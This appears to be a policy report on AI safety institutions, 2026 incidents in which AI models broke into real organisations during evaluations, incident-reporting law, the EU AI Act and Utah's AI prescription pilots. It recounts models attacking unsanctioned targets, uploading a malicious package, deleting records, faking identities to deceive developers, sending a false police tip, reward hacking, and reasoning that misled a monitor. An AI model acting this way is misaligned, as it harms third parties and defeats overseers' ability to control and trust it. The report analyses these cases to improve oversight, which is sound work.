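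The objection is stronger for dangers that arise outside the task. In the summer of 2026, several AI systems attacked real organisations while taking security tests. The institute built a simulation to measure this behaviour only after those attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, and sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers. GPT-6 Astra did all of this inside the simulation, before its public release.

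The institute did not predict the first incidents in time, but it had a test within about two months of the first press reports and used it to discover that a new model was worse in this respect. That is a reasonable standard for a safety institution if people can recover from the first incident. For a danger that might do irreversible damage the first time, the institute would need to look for smaller signs beforehand, which is a good reason to spend staff time on open-ended testing and reading the records.

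### Exercises for the people in charge

Testing a model does not test the institution that has to respond to the results. Zero Energy showed what two models could do to a network, but not whether the institute could reach the right minister over a weekend or whether a company would delay a launch if officials asked. The US Navy used its war games at Newport to train people for decisions of this kind, and an AI safety institution needs similar exercises.

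In April 2026 the institute reported that it had put an AI agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute also spent two weeks using AI models to search a test copy of the platform for security mistakes, and fixed several real ones. Both were good checks on the institute's computers, but neither required its leaders to make decisions in a crisis.

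Simulated attacks on working organisations come closer, because they test whether the defenders notice and respond. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, describes two such attacks by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that had very different outcomes. The comparison is useful because an attack's success depends partly on the defenders, which is also why Zero Energy's lack of them is a problem.

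CISA has also held discussion exercises about AI incidents. In June 2024, more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours working through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, and CISA held a second exercise that September. The exercises led to a playbook, published in January 2025, that explains how companies can share information about such incidents and what CISA may do with that information. However, the exercises covered a narrower subject than an AI emergency, and the playbook does not establish who can order a company to stop.

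The RAND Corporation has run exercises on that larger subject, in which players act as the US president's senior national security advisers during a crisis over very advanced AI. Such exercises can show officials which decisions they are unprepared for. But RAND is outside government, so its findings lead to changes only if an agency takes responsibility for them.

The dates in November 2026 would make a realistic scenario for Britain. In the exercise, a company plans to launch a model on Tuesday. On the Friday before, the institute finds that the model can take over a well-defended network in every run. Players from the institute, the NCSC, the company and the minister's office have to decide whom to tell, whether to ask for a delay, and what to do if the company refuses. Observers could time each decision, assign every problem to a named official, and run the exercise again six months later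 to see whether the group was faster.

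## AI test incidents in 2026 and how fast they were corrected

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a sealed test environment and had then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests and found that Claude models had also attacked real organisations. Anthropic's reports include enough dates to measure how long each step of the correction took.

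### Four break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. All six runs were capture-the-flag puzzles in environments owned by Irregular, a security firm that builds such tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, so the test machines were online without either company knowing.

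In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and instead found and attacked a real company with the same name. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, which removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had installed it, and through one of them the model got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

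In August, while gathering records for the evaluator METR, Anthropic noticed that its earlier search had missed some runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched about 481 million records. A first filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious.

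### A false tip and 20 visa applications

Other tests used ordinary websites. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page had no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not rule out sending forms.

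The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed the tip two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with several other cases. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes much of the report. One model had used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server. Another had obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee. Anthropic did not name the organisations, but a State Department official said a Claude model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident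 reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it should stop. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. That fairly describes what happened, but a false witness statement can mislead detectives and hurt a victim's family. The police website's spam filter, not Anthropic, prevented that harm.

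### Where the time went

The table gives the dates for Anthropic's cases.

| Step | January break-in | Three later break-ins | Visa applications | Police tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | January | April at the earliest | May and August | 18 July |
| Detection | August | 23–24 July | Unknown | 28 September |
| Internal decision | August, to widen the search | 23 July, to stop all hacking tests | Unknown | Unknown |
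| Notice to those affected | By 9 September | From 27 July | 8 October | 7 October |
| Public disclosure | 9 September | 30 July | 9 October | 9 October |
| Change of practice | By 31 August | By 31 August | By 9 October | By 9 October |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the detection date for the police tip, citing a local television station. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, nine more to tell the police and another two to publish. The delay in detecting and reporting the tip was therefore closer to 12 weeks than the two months the police complained about.

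Detection was the slowest step wherever the dates are known. The January break-in went unnoticed for at least six months, and the earliest of the other three for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic had not been looking at most of the evidence. Once it knew, it moved quickly, stopping its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It notified the affected organisations three days after confirming the break-ins, though it could not immediately reach one of them, and published three days after that. The Pentagon, by contrast, had requests for better vehicles on file for years and did not decide on them.

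That evidence was often explicit. In all four of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test records, after the fact. A random check of 1 percent of the 141,006 runs would have only about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six at issue.

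Anthropic caught problems much sooner where it was watching closely. In February, it saw signs that a model in training was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It discarded three days of training and restarted from a point before the model had learned the habit.

Starting in early April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, because it expected more capable models to attract stronger attackers and its own use of AI agents was growing fast. It admits that this effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran. A test full of fictional companies had seemed low-risk. Anthropic correctly predicted that its models would need better containment, but its staff did not apply that prediction to the evaluations in which models practised attacks with their usual safeguards switched off.

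### Whether the lesson spread

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching within two days, faster than lessons spread in any of the military cases. But the disclosure came too late to prevent Anthropic's four break-ins.

Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These dates do not show whether the break-ins happened before or after the warning on 21 July. If they happened before, Meta and Google may have heard the news, searched their records and found old cases, as Anthropic did. If they happened after, the companies had been warned and did not act in time.

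The four companies' cases were also of different kinds. OpenAI's models had to break out of a sealed environment, while Anthropic's went through a connection that someone had left open. In September, OpenAI published six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to Fortune. Counting public incidents is a poor way to rank the companies, because the count partly depends on how hard each one looked and how much it chose to publish.

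The clearest failure to spread the lesson was inside Anthropic, where staff had learned to check the hacking tests but not to watch every test that was online. Of the 20 visa applications, 19 were submitted in August, after the company had published its first report and while it was rebuilding its hacking tests. Until then it had focused its reviews on cybersecurity, although other tests also gave models access to the internet. The search of 481 million records covered many other kinds of test, but it was meant to find cases as serious as the break-ins, which may be why the police tip went unnoticed for another 19 days.

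In October Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic has built a tool to detect and block such actions, which blocked every case in the October report. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Anthropic built the tool to stop those kinds of behaviour. Anthropic should also test it on cases that its builders have not seen.

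### More than a faulty setup

Anthropic says none of its four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. But incidents can also happen when the environment is set up correctly. OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

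In July, Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It said the models had been told they were offline, so they arguably had good reason to think everything they found was part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation after running experiments on the records.

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during its attack, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the attack, its written reasoning had clearly included this judgment for only about 1 percent. The model had usually described new evidence as part of the simulation, even when real security companies installed its package.

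The researchers also replayed the attack from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of replays. Only a line stating plainly that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

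Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was knowingly lying or had goals beyond the exercise, but it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. If a false belief had been the only cause, accurate instructions would be enough to fix the problem.

Instructions help, but their effect fades. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent if the reminder came three turns earlier. The actual run lasted more than 1,800 actions. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the limits in every prompt, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Because the effect of reminders fades, the new rules that do not depend on the model are probably more useful. These require testers to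 check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor every run as it happens.

A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's new systems, which reads this reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The live system that blocks dangerous actions reliably caught the same behaviour. Monitors therefore need to check where the traffic is going as well as what the model writes about it.

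In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Newer models did better, but Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were still willing to do so about 30 percent of the time. In July, Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. That decision now looks partly like luck, because the model carried on in most replays.

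### Relying on the company's own account

Most of what the public knows about the break-ins comes from Anthropic. The two organisations it reached first had not noticed anything, and Anthropic has not named the victims. Its account changed a good deal in 41 days. The September report added a fourth break-in and replaced the main explanation. It also says Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July report had not mentioned.

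The July explanation also suited Anthropic, since a misconfigured test is less alarming than a model that behaves badly. But Anthropic corrected itself in public, released a record of the worst case so that others could check its analysis, and admitted that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said. A company that only wanted to protect its reputation would have had little reason to run those experiments, let alone publish them.

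The September report is limited because Anthropic used AI systems to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The October cases were a little easier for outsiders to check because the police and the State Department gave their own accounts.

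### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU have all passed rules on reporting serious AI incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

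| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Would it cover the 2026 cases? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not |
| New York | 72 hours | Probably not, even once in force |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Perhaps the break-ins |

California's definition is narrow. It covers theft or loss of control of a model only if this leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York largely follows the same definition. Nobody has reported any injuries from the 2026 cases, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four break-ins. It is less clear whether the EU's rules cover models still in testing, and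 possible EU investigations may help settle this.

After Anthropic's October report, the White House demanded that AI companies disclose and fix security incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) was the first report of this demand. According to Aydogan, the White House called it "a critical national security obligation" in its statement but gave no penalties or means of enforcement.

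None of these deadlines would have made much difference, because they start when a company learns of an incident. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied to the police tip, Anthropic would have had to report it by 1 October, six days sooner than it did, cutting the delay from 81 days to 75. In the July cases, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach within three days of confirming the break-ins, faster than the EU code requires. The state laws and the EU code also require reports to a government office, but the people who most needed to know were those whose systems a model had entered.

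A rule requiring companies to look for incidents would have helped more. Regulators could require companies to monitor any internet-connected test live, and to search old records within, say, three weeks of another company disclosing a new kind of incident. If Anthropic had searched all its online tests for unauthorised actions by mid-August, it could have found the police tip about six weeks earlier and might have prevented some of the visa applications. The work seems manageable, since Anthropic searched 481 million records in little more than a month.

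### The case against haste and blame

Anthropic blames some of its July mistakes on its wish to publish quickly. It chose a faster search, which missed the fourth break-in, and it explained the models' behaviour before studying it properly. A legal deadline of a few days would produce more reports with similar mistakes. Early publication can also expose a victim that has not yet repaired its systems, which is one reason Anthropic gives for withholding names.

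Blaming companies for the incidents they report could do more damage than haste. Anthropic found its break-ins because it chose to look, and the first victims it contacted might otherwise never have known. If regulators and the press punish whichever company reports the most incidents, the next company will be safest keeping fewer records and searching them less. Anthropic says it uses "blameless postmortems", an engineering practice in which staff ask what allowed an error to happen instead of whose fault it was. The German army's reviews after the Polish campaign similarly depended on officers being able to report their own units' failures without much fear for their careers.

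But a practice can protect employees who report mistakes without protecting the company from all consequences. The Philadelphia police had done nothing wrong and were entitled to complain. A regulator could be more lenient about incidents that a company finds and reports promptly than about those it hides or never looks for, so companies would still have a reason to look.

Reporting facts quickly is also easier to defend than explaining them quickly. Within a day or two, a company can tell a victim what happened to the victim's systems and publish a short notice describing the kind of failure, without saying why the model did it. If OpenAI had delayed its July disclosure by 41 days, the time Anthropic took to correct its first account, Anthropic might not have started searching until September. In that case, it would have kept running hacking tests on machines it wrongly thought were offline.

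## Rules written to be revised in the EU and Utah

Regulators who discover that a reporting rule covers too few incidents usually have to ask a legislature to change it, which can take years. They can save some of that time if the rule came with a plan for revising it. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) calls this planned adaptation and sets two conditions for it. A government has to commit in advance to re-examining the rule from scratch, and someone has to systematically collect new evidence for that review. In practice, someone also needs the authority to change the rule afterwards.

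### Five programmes out of 32

McCray and his colleagues looked for examples in the US federal government, mostly in environment, health and safety, and found 32 candidates. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the agency had carried out the promised review, or because the agency had changed only minor requirements such as paperwork. Some agencies had changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency had published a series of reports on how its old rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the reports to adjust a rule.

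That left five programmes, which covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The air pollution programme is the most complete. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on six pollutants every five years. Outside scientists check a summary of the research before policy officials consider a new limit. The reviews have often been late, and several began only after lawsuits, but they have changed what the agency regulates. It first regulated visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres when studies linked smaller particles to more harm, and later particles under 2.5 micrometres.

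The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, rather than reviewing aircraft safety on a schedule. It has made well over 10,000 recommendations across all kinds of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80 percent of them. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice.

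In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rule. Congress or other outsiders usually had to impose the arrangement, because agencies worried about looking indecisive and had little money for reopening old decisions. McCray and colleagues also argue that planned reviews create evidence, since nobody has much reason to pay for research on a question the government has closed. Their survey shows that planned adaptation is possible, but they did not test whether it produces better rules than ordinary lawmaking. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) describes a 2016 conference that extended the idea to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

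Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser make a more general case for revisable AI rules in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. They argue that governments don't have to choose between acting now on poor information and waiting for better information, because they can act and then revise. They recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains feared passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the danger of exploding pressure vessels. They want regulators to gather evidence for as long as a rule is in force and to keep improving how they learn. They don't specify who should have the power to revise a rule or how often, and the American programmes are a better guide to that.

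### What the EU can change quickly

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) uses it as an example of lawmaking that is too slow for AI. Legislators were still negotiating the Act when general-purpose models took off, so they could add a clause on these models. Reuel and Undheim argue that if the models had come a few years later, the Act might have been largely ineffective for them.

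A general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power to change this number as technology advances, so Reuel and Undheim are mistaken when they also complain that the Act has no provision for updating it. Other parts of the system can also change without a new law, and the table gives the procedure for each. The times for the threshold and the guidelines are estimates, while the others reflect what has happened so far.

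| Part | Who can change it, and how | Realistic time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Act itself, including its bans, duties, fines, exemptions and dates | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | 8 months for the 2026 amendments, over 3 years for the original |
| Computing threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which they can extend to six | 6 to 12 months |
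| Code of practice for general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office, with outside experts and companies | About 10 months for the first version |
| Guidelines on how the Commission interprets the Act | The Commission alone | A few months |
| Technical standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Over 3 years, and unfinished in summer 2026 |

The threshold will need changing. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, then after two years a model could match one that took 10²⁵ calculations with only a ninth as many, which would put it below the threshold. Developers also use more computing power every year, so models no longer near the frontier will cross it. The Commission can act more quickly on a single dangerous model by designating it as a systemic risk, even if it is below the threshold. A panel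 of independent scientists can prompt it to do so.

The code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Guidelines are the easiest part to change. They are also the weakest, because the EU's courts can reject the Commission's interpretation of the Act.

Standards were the slowest part. They translate broad duties, such as managing risk, into steps that an engineer can follow. Keeping this detail out of the law is supposed to make it easier to update. The Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025. In summer 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* described the work as continuing. By then, it had taken more than four times as long as amending the Act.

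### The postponed deadlines

The EU had to amend the Act partly because the standards were late. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules on "high-risk" systems. The deadline for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and education moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The deadline for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The law firm Cooley says the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

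The legislators' stated reasons were that the standards were late, that national governments had been slow to set up the bodies that would assess and supervise these systems, and that complying had become a heavier burden than expected. The Trump administration had also pressed the EU to loosen its rules for large American companies, according to The Regulatory Review. Both explanations could be true, since a government under pressure to delay a rule can do so more easily if the rule isn't ready.

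By McCray's standard, the postponement was mostly a change without learning. The high-risk rules had not started to apply, so nobody had evidence of how well they worked. Legislators had learned only that companies and governments were not ready for them. The amending law also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Legislators did cite new evidence for these bans, the spread of "nudification" apps since 2024. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the bans began to apply on 2 December 2026.

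The Commission must review the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses each year and consider whether to change them. But the 2026 changes came in a broader package to simplify EU law, and legislators had to rush them through before a deadline.

### Enforcement and the research exemption

The amendments did not change the date of full enforcement for developers of general-purpose models. Their duties had applied since August 2025, and the AI Office took on its full role in enforcing them on 2 August 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). The Next Web reported that month that the Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

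The first large test may come soon. According to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October how they test and contain their models, because of the break-ins during their tests. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the break-ins. The Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Several of the models involved were unreleased when they attacked real systems, which is the situation the exemption describes.

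There are good arguments against applying the exemption. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation. These models were acting on the real internet, but Anthropic thought they were inside a laboratory or simulation. A stronger argument is that the exemption does not protect tests of models already on sale, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The Act also gives developers some duties before release, such as notifying the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so legislators cannot have meant to leave all unreleased models unregulated.

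If the lawyers are right, the gap is in the part of the system that was deliberately made slowest to change. The Commission could publish guidelines within months on how it reads the exemption, but a company could challenge them in court. To remove the doubt, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again. The last amendment took eight months, even with a deadline, and mostly gave companies more time. Extending the Act to research inside AI companies would probably meet much more opposition.

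### Utah's acne pilot

Utah uses small trials to decide what its rules should be. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes this as a learn-as-it-goes approach. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in May 2024, can sign an agreement that adjusts or sets aside a rule for one company and one product, but the agency that regulates the activity must also sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice or end it at any time for any reason. Each year, the office reports its findings to the legislature and recommends changes to the law.

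On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI system diagnoses acne and issues a first prescription without a doctor's appointment. Patients, who must be adults, answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. The company's plan has three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

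| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | One physician checks 10% of each month's prescriptions, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person | None given |

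Becker's Hospital Review described the last check as weekly, but the company's announcement describes it as monthly. To move to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. Even if the first patient signed up on launch day, the third stage could not begin before 28 December.

### What 100 cases can reveal

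If the system makes a certain dangerous mistake once in every 50 cases, the chance that any one case is free of it is 0.98, and the chance that 100 cases in a row are free of it is 0.98^100, or about 0.13. The mistake therefore has an 87 percent chance of appearing at least once in the first stage. The same calculation for rarer mistakes, and for 500 cases, gives these results.

| How often the mistake occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100 cases | Chance of seeing it in 500 cases |
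| --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 50 | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 500 | 18% | 63% |
| Once in 5,000 | 2% | 10% |

Reviewing the first 100 patients is therefore a good way to find common mistakes, but it will probably miss rare ones. If no serious harm occurs in 500 cases, the state can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 167. The table also assumes that physicians recognise every mistake they see, but they would miss errors that both they and the system tend to make.

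The 95 percent target, which allows five disagreements in 100 cases, has a similar weakness. A system that agrees with physicians 90 percent of the time in the long run has about a 6 percent chance of passing by luck, and one with a 93 percent rate has about a 29 percent chance.

The third stage adds less evidence than it may seem to. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 100 of them, they have a 2 percent chance each month of seeing a mistake that occurs once in 5,000 cases. Over a year the chance rises to about 21 percent, while two or three patients would probably have received the bad prescription. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch more, because a patient with a bad reaction is likely to complain. It won't catch mistakes that neither the patient nor the system notices, such as treating another condition as acne.

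For acne, this may be good enough, since most mistakes would do little damage and a patient can stop using a cream. Utah's stated policy is to demand more evidence as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo, and it has excluded controlled drugs and emergency care from its prescribing pilots. But if a state expanded a pilot from 500 patients to 100,000, it should expect about 20 cases of any mistake that affects one patient in 5,000. The first 500 patients would probably not have revealed that mistake.

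### Evidence from an earlier pilot

Utah has more experience with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Its pilot began in October 2025. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state began an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack and that there was little solid evidence of benefits.

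After five months, physicians were still approving every renewal, and the state had made the next stage harder to reach. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total before its system could send prescriptions straight to a pharmacist. Lists of approved medicines in these pilots run to about 200, so the 250 renewals could have included barely one for some drugs. Doctronic now needs 250 renewals for each group of medicines. A mistake that occurs once in 500 cases has a 39 percent chance of appearing in each group's 250 renewals. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

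*Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises a draft law on AI in medicine that the office published on 24 November 2026. Under the draft, a physician's review counts as "meaningful" only if the physician assesses each patient's result before the patient receives it, with enough time and information to reject it. Checking only a sample of results, or checking them afterwards, does not count. Nolla's second and third stages would therefore not qualify, and the system could run that way only under a temporary agreement with the state. No agreement could waive liability for malpractice.

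The draft came seven weeks after Nolla's launch, too soon for Utah to have learned much from that pilot. Doctronic's first year more likely influenced it. The state has proposed a limit on unsupervised AI while the companies testing it are still collecting results, and has invited comments before the 2027 legislative session.

### How the two systems compare

| | EU | Utah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Companies' documents and incident reports, consultations, and the Commission's own tests of models | Monthly reports on each pilot, with key figures that the state checks |
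| Authority | Divided among legislators, the Commission, national bodies and standards committees | The AI office and the regulating agency sign each agreement, and the legislature changes the law |
| Reversibility | A rule lasts until someone changes it, but the Commission can restrict a model | An agreement expires unless the state extends it, and the state can end it early |
| Speed | Months for guidelines, years for standards | Weeks for a stage of a pilot, and up to a year for a new law |

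Utah does better on most of these points, largely because it chose an easier problem. It deals with one company and a few hundred patients at a time, and physicians can usually tell within weeks whether a treatment was right. The EU has to write rules for 27 countries and for models that millions of people already use. It also can't run a pilot for the gravest dangers. Once a company has published a model's weights, no regulator can take them back.

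Ending an agreement is also easier than improving it. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Utah Office of AI Policy's contract with Nolla, requires all parties, including the company, to sign any change to the safety plan. Nolla would probably accept a stricter condition if it would otherwise lose its permission. But the state would have less leverage over a service that hundreds of thousands of residents relied on.

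The EU could still adopt expiry dates like Utah's. Under the Act, an exemption or a postponement lasts until the date legislators chose, whatever happens in the meantime. Legislators could instead have made the high-risk rules take effect a few months after the standards were ready, with a final date in case the standards committees were late again.

### Uncertainty, lobbying and rules that only loosen

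McCray and colleagues suspect that many companies would rather have a bad rule than one that keeps upsetting their plans. The EU's postponement shows why. The final text appeared in the EU's official journal nine days before the original date of 2 August 2026. Companies that had prepared for that date had already paid for work that slower rivals could now put off for 16 months. If governments often do this, companies will learn to wait. Regular reviews at known dates would cause less trouble than an emergency amendment because companies could plan for them.

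Each revision also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. Reuel and Undheim list regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant for them, among the risks of adaptive governance. When the Commission reopened the AI Act, campaign groups that had fought for it feared losing what they had won. Repeated rounds of lobbying favour the companies because they have more money than these groups.

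Separating the people who assess evidence from those who change the rules gives some protection, because lobbyists then have to dispute published findings. Utah separates these roles only partly. Its AI office negotiates the agreements, audits the companies and recommends laws, and one of its three official aims is to foster innovation. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported that the state was bringing in outside evaluators. The office says they will vet new proposals, but it will approve the evaluators itself.

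The state's medical board has been a more independent critic. In April 2026 it wrote to the office with concerns about the Doctronic pilot, including that financial motives might override physicians' duty to patients. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it had no financial interest in the outcome and that the system must pass complicated cases to a physician. The law firm Hooper Lundy expects similar disputes in other states with such programmes. Such a dispute is useful as long as the office has to answer in public.

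A staged pilot can also become a schedule for removing supervision. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that in several of Utah's pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Nolla's plan, as ABC News describes it, sets conditions for reducing a physician's involvement but none for restoring it. Parts of the EU's amendments also lean toward loosening the rules. They let the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products that other laws already cover, provided protection does not fall.

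Besides loosening some rules, Utah tightened Doctronic's conditions and the EU added bans. But officials had to decide on each of those changes, whereas Nolla's plan sets out in advance how review can become lighter. Utah could also write into its agreements when review must become stricter. For example, physicians could go back to approving every prescription if agreement in a monthly sample fell below 95 percent, or after one serious injury. The same should happen when a company replaces its model, because the first 500 cases would be evidence about a system that patients no longer use.

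## Proposals to slow AI so that correction can keep up

Utah can experiment with AI prescriptions for acne because most errors there are easy to undo. But some AI mistakes might be irrecoverable errors, which leave a safety institution no chance to learn from them and correct them. For example, an AI system might help someone release an engineered virus that kills billions of people, or it might permanently escape human control.

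AI may also move faster than the institution. In late 2024 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, which it did not get. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he now hopes at best to remove 80 percent of the risk with 20 percent of the effort he would have wanted. He adds that governments neglected preparations that would help people survive an attack, such as agreeing in advance to buy vaccines.

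### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described a choice between anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, and resilience, which is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to learn from them. He thought governments relied too much on anticipation. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and money spent on preventing all of them can't be used to build general resources, such as wealth and knowledge, that help with almost any danger.

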